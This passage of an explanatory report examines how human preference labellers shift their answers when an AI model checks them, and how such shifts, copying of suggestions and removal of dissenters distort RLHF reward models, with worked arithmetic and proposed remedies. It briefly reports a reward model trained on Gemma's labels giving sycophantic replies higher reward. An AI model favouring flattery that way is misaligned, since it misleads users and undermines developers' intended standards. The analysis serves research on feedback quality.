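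Another LLM judge then scored how specific each reason was and checked whether it fitted the annotator's labels and the facts of the scenario. The researchers reviewed annotators whose reasons the judge had flagged often, and removed those they confirmed as poor, along with all their annotations. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

The human review protects annotators from some of the judge's mistakes, but researchers only review the annotators the judge selects. A careless annotator who writes specific, consistent reasons may escape review. Reviewers may also agree with the judge too readily, as evaluators did in the interview experiment where they could see an AI's scores.

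Annotators had plenty of room for honest disagreement. Two people who compared the same pair agreed on the better message 78 percent of the time. LLMs could not reliably settle who was right. The researchers labelled 30 pairs themselves and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with their labels about leaks. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The annotators' majority view scored 0.62, while four leading models working without the annotations averaged 0.45. The auditing judge had a different task, so these figures don't give its error rate, but they are a reason not to treat an annotator's disagreement with a model as carelessness.

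PrivacyAlign audited every reason, so it has no unaudited labels for comparison. It describes how such checks work but can't show how much they change people's answers.

### Adapting to the judge

Labels can shift towards the checking model's judgments because workers adapt to the model, because they copy its suggestions, or because the company removes workers who disagree with it. These causes need to be distinguished because each requires a different remedy.

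Workers can adapt only if they know or suspect that a model is checking them. Requiring written reasons may make them more likely to adapt. Suppose an annotator finds one message intrusive but can't say exactly why, while the case for the other rests on facts that a program can easily verify. If the annotator thinks they will be removed for giving vague reasons, they may choose the message that is easier to defend. Their reason would then be specific and match the label, so an audit would find nothing wrong.

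### Copying the model's suggestions

Workers can also copy a model's answer if they see it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw the themes chosen by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, which are both old models now.

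The table compares the majority labels from the two kinds of group. F1 measures a model's accuracy from 0 to 1, and it falls when the model adds wrong labels or misses right ones.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

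The models' labels were the same in both columns. Their measured accuracy rose because the researchers were now comparing those labels with answers from people who had seen them. A developer who tested a model this way would think it far more accurate than if people had answered without seeing its suggestions.

Annotators followed the suggestions about as often whether or not the screen said they came from AI. They didn't work faster with the suggestions, although they also had to spend time rating them. They didn't fail simple comprehension questions significantly more often either, so they had not just stopped reading.

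Some of the change may be an improvement, because a suggestion can help people notice a theme they missed. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it can't show which labels were better. Some annotators may also have followed the suggestions because they thought the researchers wanted them to. They would then have been adapting to the researchers as well as copying the suggestions.

These labels identified themes, and people may hold a preference more firmly than a judgement about which theme fits. Annotators also saw the suggestions before they answered. In PrivacyAlign, the AI comparison came after they answered and recommended neither message, so annotators there would probably copy less.

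### Removing people who disagree

Removing workers on an AI's advice can shift the labels even if the workers never see its ratings and don't know that it is checking them. Suppose 100 workers compare the same two replies, and 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. An LLM judge that also favours A rates the reasons given for B as less convincing. The company follows its advice and removes 10 percent of the workers who chose A and 40 percent of those who chose B. This raises A's share of the labels from 60 percent to about 69 percent.

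| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Removed | 6 | 16 | |
| Remaining | 54 | 24 | 69% |

Support for A rises from 60 to 69 percent, though nobody changed an answer. If the company removed workers at the same rates again, support would reach 77 percent. Removing the same share of each group would have left support at 60 percent.

Two workers picked at random would agree 52 percent of the time before the first removals and 57 percent afterwards. The company could easily mistake this increase for better quality, since higher agreement usually counts as a sign of more careful labelling. Here, agreement rises because the company has removed a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

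In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) removed two of 44 annotator accounts based only on their disagreement with an LLM. The annotators matched phrases in British car adverts to a list of each car's features, a task where answers can be plainly wrong. The researchers had planned to flag people only if they agreed poorly with both the LLM and other annotators, but there was too little overlap between annotators for this rule to flag anyone.

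They were probably right to do so, because a manual check of the affected records showed that both annotators had misread the task. One phrase, "Alarm", was linked to a power socket and a steering wheel. But the researchers then replaced the 30 records with the LLM's answers. Agreement between humans and the LLM rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693, which was inevitable because the LLM's answers had replaced ones that differed from them. Agreement among the humans did not change.

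With preferences, a manual check is less conclusive, because there may be no mistake to find. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method that could confuse unusual taste with carelessness. It shows chatbot users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and estimates how attentive each user is from how often they prefer the stronger one:

share of choices for the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)

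Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 70 percent of the time has an attentiveness of 1, and one who picks it 50 percent of the time, as a coin toss would, has 0. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style half the time would also get 0, and the method would discard their labels. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that μ is the same for everyone, and suggest grouping similar users when it isn't.

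Keeping the model out of the decision to exclude people helps, but it doesn't fully protect minority views. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tested two metrics against the judgements of 46 contractors, and a separate team could exclude people only on grounds that involved neither metric. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 percent. However, one of the permitted grounds was low agreement with other annotators. In the example with 100 workers, those who prefer B agree with fewer colleagues than those who prefer A, so a strict enough agreement rule would also remove the minority.

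### Preferences under AI review

None of these studies compares preference labels from people who expect AI review with labels from people who expect human review or no review. They therefore don't directly measure how much AI review changes labellers' choices.

In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, people wrote differently for ChatGPT than for a human. That result can substitute for part of this comparison. Labellers' written reasons are also short pieces of paid writing, so labellers may well write those differently for an AI too.

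But a caption writer doesn't have to choose between two options, so the experiment can't show whether a labeller would pick a different reply. Everyone in it expected to be evaluated in some way, so it also can't show the effect of being reviewed at all. The writers could lose only a small bonus, while a labeller may lose their job.

A direct test would have to tell every group the same thing about how their labels will be used. In the ultimatum experiments, knowing about training was enough to change people's choices, so if the groups knew different things about it, the effect could be mistaken for an effect of the reviewer.

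## What a reward model learns from adapted answers

Nobody has measured how far AI review shifts preference labels, but the mathematics of reward models shows what a given shift would do.

### From labels to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that each reply has a reward, a number for how good it is, and that the chance of a labeller preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

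P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance of choosing A. The chance is 73 percent if A's reward is 1 higher and 95 percent if it is 3 higher.

The developer sees only the choices and has to work back to the rewards. In the simplest case, a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as how analytical and how warm it is. The developer starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how probable they make each choice that the labellers made, and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write the quantity to minimise as follows:

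loss = −average of log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

Each label shifts the reward model's weights towards the features of the chosen reply, and the shift is larger when the model had given that choice a low probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward. If two replies differ only by one unit of analysis and 73 percent of labellers choose the more analytical one, the weight on analysis comes out at about 1. Real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features, but developers usually train them with the same loss.

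### How a shared shift reverses a ranking

As an invented example, suppose labellers care equally about analysis and warmth, giving each a true weight of 1. They believe an AI is checking their work and prefers analysis, so they label as if the weights were 1.3 and 0.7. Reply A is 1 unit more analytical than reply B and 1.2 units less warm. A's reward is 0.2 lower than B's under the true weights (1 − 1.2), and 45 percent of honest labels would favour A. A's reward is 0.46 higher under the weights the labellers use (1.3 − 0.84), and 61 percent of their labels favour A.

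Now suppose the labellers are honest but careless, and random slips reverse 20 percent of their labels. A keeps four fifths of its 45 percent and gains a fifth of B's 55 percent, which gives it 47 percent and leaves B ahead with 53 percent. Random slips shrink the gap, but they can't change the ranking unless they reverse more than half the labels.

The difference grows when the developer trains a chatbot on the rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(reward gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the original chatbot gave each reply half the time and that λ is 0.1.

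| | Labels favouring A | Reward gap (A − B) | Trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 20% reversed at random | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |
| Adapted labels | 61% | 0.46 | 99% |

A change of 16 percentage points in the labels has almost completely reversed what the chatbot does. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

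In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the same formula to argue that distressing work could bias labels. In their example, stress affects a fifth of the labels and makes each of those 15 percentage points more likely to favour one kind of reply. Overall support for that kind rises from 50 to 53 percent, which adds 0.12 to its reward. With λ at 0.1, the chatbot's odds of producing it would more than triple. Their figures are also hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any shift that labellers share, whatever causes it.

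Experimental evidence supports both halves of this comparison. Shen and colleagues randomly reversed labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the models still reached between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. As in the example, their predictions moved towards 50 percent instead of switching sides. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a newer model was also robust to 25 percent random errors. It reports similar robustness to what it calls systematic shifts, but those were errors in how strongly people rated a preference, not changes in the labellers' values.

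The evidence on shared leanings comes from labellers' tendency to choose the longer of two replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that earlier research found that training on human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight leaning of this kind. So a small shift in the labels can become noticeable in the chatbot.

### Why more labels do not help

With 100 adapted labels on A and B, the developer could be 95 percent confident that between about 51 and 71 percent of such labels favour A. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 60 and 62 percent. Only 45 percent of honest labels favour A, which is outside both ranges, so collecting more adapted labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

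Comparing more kinds of replies doesn't help either. For each feature,

reported weight = true weight + shift

and the labels depend only on the sum. Reported weights of 1.3 and 0.7 could come from true weights of 1 and 1 and shifts of 0.3 and −0.3. They could also come from people who really do prefer analysis and have not adapted at all, or from people with true weights of 1.6 and 0.4 who are hiding part of that preference. All three explanations predict the same choices for every pair of replies that anyone could write. Statisticians say that the true weights are not identified.

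Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. Someone who always picks what they like behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what they dislike. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't show which one is right, because the two are about equally simple. The observer has to add an assumption that can't be derived from the behaviour.

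Their theorem allows for any kind of irrationality, but a developer can safely assume that labellers don't systematically choose what they dislike, which rules out the absurd explanations. However, true weights of 1 and 1 and true weights of 1.3 and 0.7 both describe ordinary tastes, so the developer still can't tell which are right.

Cai and Li met the same difficulty in their method for spotting inattentive chatbot users. If users pick the stronger of two models 60 percent of the time, they may be fully attentive and prefer it that often, or its replies may always be better and the users may be choosing almost at random. Cai and Li add outside knowledge, for example that attentive people would prefer the stronger model at most 70 percent of the time. The equivalent for AI scrutiny would be an assumption about how people label when no AI is checking, together with some labels collected without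 AI checking.

Response times might also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows in theory that they can identify rewards that choices alone cannot. But when an AI is checking the answers, a slow answer could mean either that the two replies are about equally good or that the labeller is working out which answer will pass the check.

### When people know the rule

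Computer scientists have studied adaptation most closely in decisions about applicants. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people by their features. Contestant sees the rule and can change those features, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted without too large a penalty.

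Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which is highly correlated with success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books. In the model, acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so a family will buy the books it needs if they cost less than 2 units in total. Suppose a book costs 0.02 units and the school wants children whose homes originally had more than 50 books. It can require 150. A family with 51 books will buy the missing 99 for 1.98 units, but a family with 50 won't pay 2 units for 100. The school admits exactly the children it wants, although some families waste money on books that nobody reads.

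Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of changing features has a fairly simple structure. They proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the general case. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers' estimate of how difficult it was for spammers to change features was inaccurate.

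The school succeeds because it knows which way families will adapt and how hard it is for them to do so. A developer who knew that labellers overstate the weight they give analysis by 0.3 could likewise subtract 0.3 from the fitted weight. But labellers usually have to guess what an AI checker rewards, and the developer would have to guess what they guessed. A bank that models applicants this way eventually learns who repaid their loans, but no later event shows the developer which reply a labeller really preferred.

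### Retraining on people who keep adapting

Developers can train a reward model in several rounds. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how they can refine it with replies from the updated chatbot and further human feedback. If people adapt to each new model, every round of training changes the data for the next.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, in which people respond to a rule by changing their features.

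Suppose a developer uses its latest reward model to check labellers. The labellers' true weight on analysis is 1, but they add 30 percent of the weight they think the checker gives it, and they guess that weight correctly. If the first checker has a weight of 1, the labels imply a weight of 1.3. When the next checker is trained on those labels, the implied weight rises to 1.39. It rises to about 1.42 in the following round and eventually settles at 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. Retraining then changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The model predicts new labels as well as it can, so the developer sees no sign that the weight is 43 percent too high.

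Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable weight. If labellers added the checker's full weight to their own, the weight would rise by 1 every round. Labellers might also push back, as people did when they rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI. They might find the model too analytical and report a weight as far below 1 as the model's is above it, then do the reverse when the model's weight is too low. The weight would then alternate between 1.3 and 0.7 indefinitely.

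Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss has a suitable shape. The proof requires, among other things, that the loss be strongly convex, which means roughly that it curves upwards like a bowl, with a single lowest point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the proof's conditions fails. Neural network losses are not generally bowl-shaped, so the theorem doesn't cover most real reward models, though they may still settle in practice.

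The order in which the two sides adapt also matters. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), when a decision-maker keeps reacting to people's latest behaviour, the process can settle where it would if the people had moved first and the decision-maker had responded.

### Pooled labels work like a vote

Labellers may also adapt to influence the chatbot, whether or not anyone is checking them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard reward models give them a reason to. The paper studied hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is unavailable to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. When a developer pools labels across hidden contexts and people compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply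 by its average share of the choices against each alternative.

Researchers have long known that voters can manipulate this rule. Suppose three labellers rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, A, C. If all five label honestly, A comes first. The two who prefer B can put B first by claiming to prefer C to A.

| | Honest labels | Two labellers misreport |
|---|---|---|
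| Borda count of A | 80% | 60% |
| Borda count of B | 70% | 70% |
| Borda count of C | 0% | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, and the two labellers get the chatbot they want. They didn't have to lie about the comparison they care about, which is between A and B.

Even honest labels can mislead when they come from different kinds of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out, even though mentioning it would help the few who need it far more than it would bother the rest. The researchers proved that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

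They also proved that if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, the reward model still ranks replies correctly by average benefit. Carelessness may often add variation of this kind, but AI scrutiny does not if it consistently makes people more likely to favor analytical replies.

To address this, they estimate a range of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the labels. They tested this on a public dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the replies explained 89 percent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent when they combined the two. The method might therefore reveal AI scrutiny if only some labellers were under it. If all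 of them adapted in the same way, their labels would agree and the range would stay narrow.

### The price of a strategyproof method

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, this labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

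Any method that prevents this completely, called a strategyproof method, can in the worst case produce a model with only 1/k of the highest possible average benefit, where k is the number of labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. That labeller may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may both be nearly worthless.

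Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the pessimistic median:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's choices.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each set.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Because each labeller's weights are uncertain, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. Score every possible model by the medians in that range that are least favourable to it, and choose the model with the best such score.

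The median limits what one person can achieve by exaggerating. Suppose five labellers' weights on warmth are −0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean is 0.66 and the median is 0.9. If the first labeller claims a weight of −10, the median stays at 0.9, but the mean drops to −1.24, and a model trained on the mean learns to avoid warmth. The pessimism in the last step guards against errors in the estimates, since a model has to do well even under unfavourable weights.

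Under this method, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting halves each time they supply four times as many labels. With enough labellers and enough labels from each, the resulting model approaches the best possible one. But the proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. It may not be possible to adjust features independently in real replies, because adding analysis can make a reply less warm. The paper also includes no experiments.

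The median protects against a few people who misreport, but AI scrutiny may affect everyone. If all five labellers understate warmth by 0.3, the median also falls by 0.3. A strategyproof method can still learn from distorted labels when people are trying to please a checker, because what they gain or lose then depends on the checker, not on the final model.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training. It shows that a model fitted to pooled labels has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that answers each question by picking a random labeller and following their choice. This procedure is strategyproof if labellers always choose the reply they prefer, with no random errors. A labeller can only vote for one of two replies, and voting for the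 one they like less makes it more likely.

The apparent conflict with the Borda result arises because the two analyses assume different uses of the rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that gives each of two replies in proportion to its support. In the example with five labellers, the two who falsely claim to prefer C to A would only make this model choose C over A more often, which they don't want. The lie helps them when the developer trains the chatbot to give the reply with the highest reward. Chatbot training is usually somewhere between the two, and the more strongly it favours high rewards, the more labellers can gain from misreporting.

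The worst cases may also be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a strategyproof method on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. It lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four areas, although in theory the loss has no upper limit. The worst case arises when a few people have a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, a pattern that did not appear in these datasets.

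### How well the example fits real labelling

The example with weights of 1.3 and 0.7 assumes a shift in the same direction as in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues, where people described themselves as more analytical for an AI. Those people wanted the assessor to choose them, but a labeller is judging a chatbot's text, and choosing the warmer reply doesn't imply that the labeller is warm or unanalytical. Labellers might still favour the analytical reply because it seems easier to defend to an AI. They might equally guess that the checker rewards length, caution or agreement with the majority. If labellers guess differently from one another, some of the shifts will cancel out.

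The size of the shift is also a guess. The measured effects on self-description are small, and there is no accepted way to convert half a point on a seven-point scale into a weight in a reward model. In the example, any shift above about 0.09 in each weight reverses the ranking of A and B, but only because the two replies were so close. Suppose that the differences in analysis and warmth between paired replies are independent, similar in size and follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.3 would then reverse the true ranking in about 9 percent of pairs, and a shift of 0.1 in about 3 percent. Most of what the reward model learned would still be right, but the errors would all be in the same direction, and training tends to amplify such errors.

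A developer has to weigh this drawback against the benefit of removing careless labels. Being reasonably sure that B beats A would take about 380 labels from honest and careful labellers, but about 1,070 if random slips reverse 20 percent of the labels. Checks that eliminated the slips would therefore cut the cost of labelling by almost two thirds, which could easily justify a small shift.

Carelessness can also bias the labels, since a hurried labeller may pick whichever reply is longer or sounds more confident. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that users may favour replies with more emojis or models that respond faster. A check that makes people read properly could reduce such biases. Removing people who disagree with the checking model is harder to defend, because it changes the labels even if nobody adapts their answers.

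### How much human labels still count

Human labels are one of several sources of feedback in 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ordinary annotators, experts, AI feedback and programs that check whether a task was done correctly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* says that developers still need some human feedback but try to use less of it to save money. But Wojtowicz and colleagues describe training on human feedback as the standard approach for the most advanced models. Cai and Li report that major companies employ full-time annotators and that ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two replies. None of these works gives the share of a current model's training that depends on human labels, so it is unclear how much distorted labels would matter overall.

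People adapting their answers should matter least for mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, and most for qualities such as warmth, tact and honesty about uncertainty, which no program can verify in the same way. People may also expect an AI checker's tastes in these qualities to differ from their own.

Replacing people with an AI labeller would remove people's reactions to being checked, but the AI has biases too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labelled replies using Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to Gemma's labels gave sycophantic replies a higher reward. The researchers could prevent this by forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviours. That rule would not catch a shift in the weights on analysis and warmth from 1 and 1 to 1.3 and 0.7,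 because both qualities are desirable and both weights stay positive.

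## Collecting feedback that is less distorted by the AI reading it

A developer who keeps using human labellers can try to change what the labellers believe about the AI reader, remove their reason to act on that belief, or measure how much their answers shift and correct for it. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from hiring, surveys and other kinds of annotation, so how well they would work on preference labels is partly guesswork.

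### Stating the criteria

Telling people the real scoring criteria changes the beliefs that lead them to adjust their answers. They no longer need to guess the criteria, so scores depend less on who guessed best. In the recorded interviews that compared unexplained and explained AI grading, the explanation removed most of the extra invention. Goergen and colleagues also found that people stopped presenting themselves as more analytical once they had questioned their beliefs about the algorithm.

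The drawback is that people can aim at a criterion once they know it, as the Edgenuity pupils did with keywords. This matters more when they can meet the criterion without having the quality it is meant to measure. A rule that a labeller's reason must match the facts of the conversation is fairly safe to publish, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to read the conversation. A rule that favours reasons of more than 40 words encourages labellers to pad their answers.

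Telling labellers what the program ignores may help most. If they learn that it compares their reasons with the facts, and that their choice of reply can't count against them, they have less cause to pick the reply that is easier to defend. But the notice has to be true. If the company also removes people who often disagree with the model, workers will realise this and won't believe the next notice. Many people won't read the notice anyway, and in experiments by Treiman and colleagues, information about AI training changed behaviour only among those who read it.

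### Adding a human reader

Adding a human reader can change both what people believe and how the company uses the score. But when applicants had to get past an algorithm first, knowing that a person would make the final decision weakened the AI assessment effect but did not eliminate it.

A developer could have a person review the work first, reading a random sample from each labeller without seeing the AI's verdict. Only that person could remove a labeller. This should give labellers less reason to please the AI, and it would stop the reviewer from anchoring on the AI's scores.

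The main drawback is the expense. Almog and colleagues paid each graduate student in their captioning experiment about 52 cents per item. At that rate, having one person check 5 percent of a million labels would cost about $26,000.

### Checking care on questions with known answers

A company that pays for labels needs a way to catch people who click at random. It can do this without grading opinions by mixing in pairs where one reply is plainly wrong, such as one that adds up a bill incorrectly or answers in the wrong language. The company scores only those pairs and tells labellers so. This acts on the second link, between what labellers believe and what they answer. They still have a reason to read carefully, but they gain nothing by guessing what an AI would prefer.

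A fairly small number of such pairs is enough. Suppose each labeller gets 20 and has to answer at least 15 correctly. Someone who guesses at random passes about 2 percent of the time, while someone who gets 95 percent of them right almost never fails. The company pays for 20 labels per person that add little to the reward model's training.

The checks have to look like the rest of the work, or people will be careful only when they spot one. In one experiment, Goergen and colleagues asked participants to add two numbers and to say whether they had ever died in an accident, and excluded the 16 of 529 who failed. Questions like these catch people who aren't reading, but Xu and Malkin point out that LLMs pass typical attention and comprehension checks, arguably more reliably than people do. A good record on earlier jobs is not enough either. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval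 rate above 98 percent, including the Mechanical Turk respondents, most of whom the researchers suspected of using a chatbot.

The "known" answers must also be facts. If the company treats the majority's preferred reply as correct, it is grading opinions again and will remove people with unusual tastes. A labeller who spots every arithmetic error may also still give little thought to which of two condolence letters is kinder.

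### Getting a judgement before showing any AI output

If labellers answer before they see an AI's suggestion, they can't copy it in their first answer. PrivacyAlign required annotators to submit a judgement before it showed them an AI comparison, then let them revise it. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that the order matters a great deal, since people who saw a model's labels first agreed with them about twice as often as people who saw none.

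The extra step takes time, but it produces useful data if the developer stores both answers. Revisions that fix a misread email should go in different directions. If most move towards what the model tends to favour, the comparison is probably steering people.

Asking labellers first doesn't stop them from adapting their answers to a checker they know will read them later. It also doesn't settle disagreements. Tamber and colleagues collected at least two annotations for each training pair and three for each test pair, and asked more people when there was no clear majority. This costs more than discarding the dissenters, but it shows whether the disagreement is real.

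### Paying for honest reports when nobody knows the right answer

Known-answer checks don't reward honest opinions, so a labeller can be careful on the facts and lazy about everything else. Peer prediction tries to reward honest opinions by basing each person's pay on how their report compares with someone else's. The name comes from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who proposed a method of this kind in 2005.

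Simply paying people to agree doesn't work. Suppose 20 percent of labellers find a certain kind of reply rude. Someone who finds such a reply rude thinks there is a 40 percent chance that another labeller will too, while someone who doesn't puts the chance at 15 percent. If the company pays 10 cents for any match, a person who finds the reply rude expects 4 cents for saying so and 6 cents for saying it isn't rude.

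One solution is to pay more for matching on a rare answer. The table compares the flat payment with a payment of 20 cents for a match on "rude" and 5 cents for a match on "not rude", assuming the other labeller is honest.

| Honest opinion | Report | Expected pay, flat | Expected pay, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | Rude | 4 cents | 8 cents |
| Rude | Not rude | 6 cents | 3 cents |
| Not rude | Rude | 1.5 cents | 3 cents |
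| Not rude | Not rude | 8.5 cents | 4.25 cents |

Under the weighted payment, both kinds of labeller earn the most by reporting honestly. But this assumes that others are honest too. If everyone always reports "rude", every pair matches and each person gets 20 cents, four times the average for honest reporting. Later versions subtract how often two people's answers match on unrelated items, so people who always give the same answer earn nothing.

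These payment rules have had mixed results in practice. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested one in a repeated online game. Players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, whereas most were honest when their pay didn't depend on matching another player. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) had more success with a related method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. But the psychologists didn't have to work through a formula, so the promise to reward honesty may have mattered more than the mathematics behind it.

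Payment can also affect who takes part and whether they do the work themselves. A trial registered for 2026, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, is designed to test how pay and performance bonuses affect the use of bots and LLMs in surveys.

Peer prediction pays labellers for answers that predict what others will report, which makes it a poor defence against the distortion caused by AI scrutiny. If most labellers lean towards the analytical reply because they think a program favours it, choosing that reply earns the payment. Taking the median of labellers' weights also fails to remove a bias that most of them share. Nor will a few cents for honesty outweigh a labeller's fear of losing the job.

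### Comparing people with and without AI scrutiny

The best way to find out whether AI scrutiny is distorting labels is to remove it for some people, chosen at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in taste, skill and mood, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's true preferences. The estimate is a difference in means:

estimated effect = average answer with AI scrutiny − average answer without it

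Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the estimate, is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s is the spread of individual answers in each group and n is the number of people in it. The true effect should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate. With 250 people per group, that is a margin of about 0.18 times the spread.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest standardised difference (d) that the developer wants to detect:

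people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets power, the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, at 80 percent. For a d of 0.25, the formula gives 251 people per group, or 502 for two groups, close to the 506 that Goergen and colleagues calculated. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so a d of 0.125 needs about 1,000 people per group.

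Preference labels are yes-or-no choices, and detecting a change in them takes more data. Detecting a change from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,560 people per group if each person labels one pair. Fewer people are needed if each labels 40 pairs, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.05 between them, 40 labels from one person give about as much information as 14 from different people, so the developer needs about 115 people per group. Treating all the labels as independent would make the result look more certain than it is, as in Tabach's study of the detection warning.

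Several details can spoil the comparison:

- Saying nothing to the comparison group is not enough. They need a true statement that no program will check their work, because they may otherwise suspect one.
- Everyone should get the same information about how the labels will train a model, since that alone can change people's choices.
- The developer should compare the labels before removing anyone, or the AI's own removals will look like adaptation.
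- It is worth asking people afterwards who they thought was checking, but not dropping those who got it wrong. The remaining groups would no longer be random.

A third group that expects a human checker would show how much of the effect comes from having any reviewer at all.

When some people skip the notice, the average shift understates how strongly those who read it react, but it is the right figure for judging how distorted the dataset is.

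A comparison group also lets the developer correct the reward model. In the invented example with weights of 1.3 and 0.7, labels from people without a checker would give a weight on analysis of about 1, so the developer could subtract 0.3 from the weight learned from everyone else's labels. The correction works only while labellers keep adapting in the same way, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison when the checker or its reputation changes.

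### Separating adaptation from carelessness

Some of the difference between the groups may come from carelessness rather than adaptation, because people may take less care when nobody checks their answers. Suppose that 70 percent of careful, honest labels favour the more analytical reply. Without a checker, people answer 30 percent of the pairs at random, which lowers the share to 64 percent. With an AI checker, they answer only 5 percent at random, and the share is 69 percent. The developer sees a 5-point shift towards analysis, although nobody has adapted an answer to suit the AI.

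Known-answer questions can separate the two if both groups get them. A person answering at random gets half of them right, so the share of careless answers (c) is twice the error rate. The developer can then estimate what the careful labels look like:

careful share = (observed share − c/2) / (1 − c)

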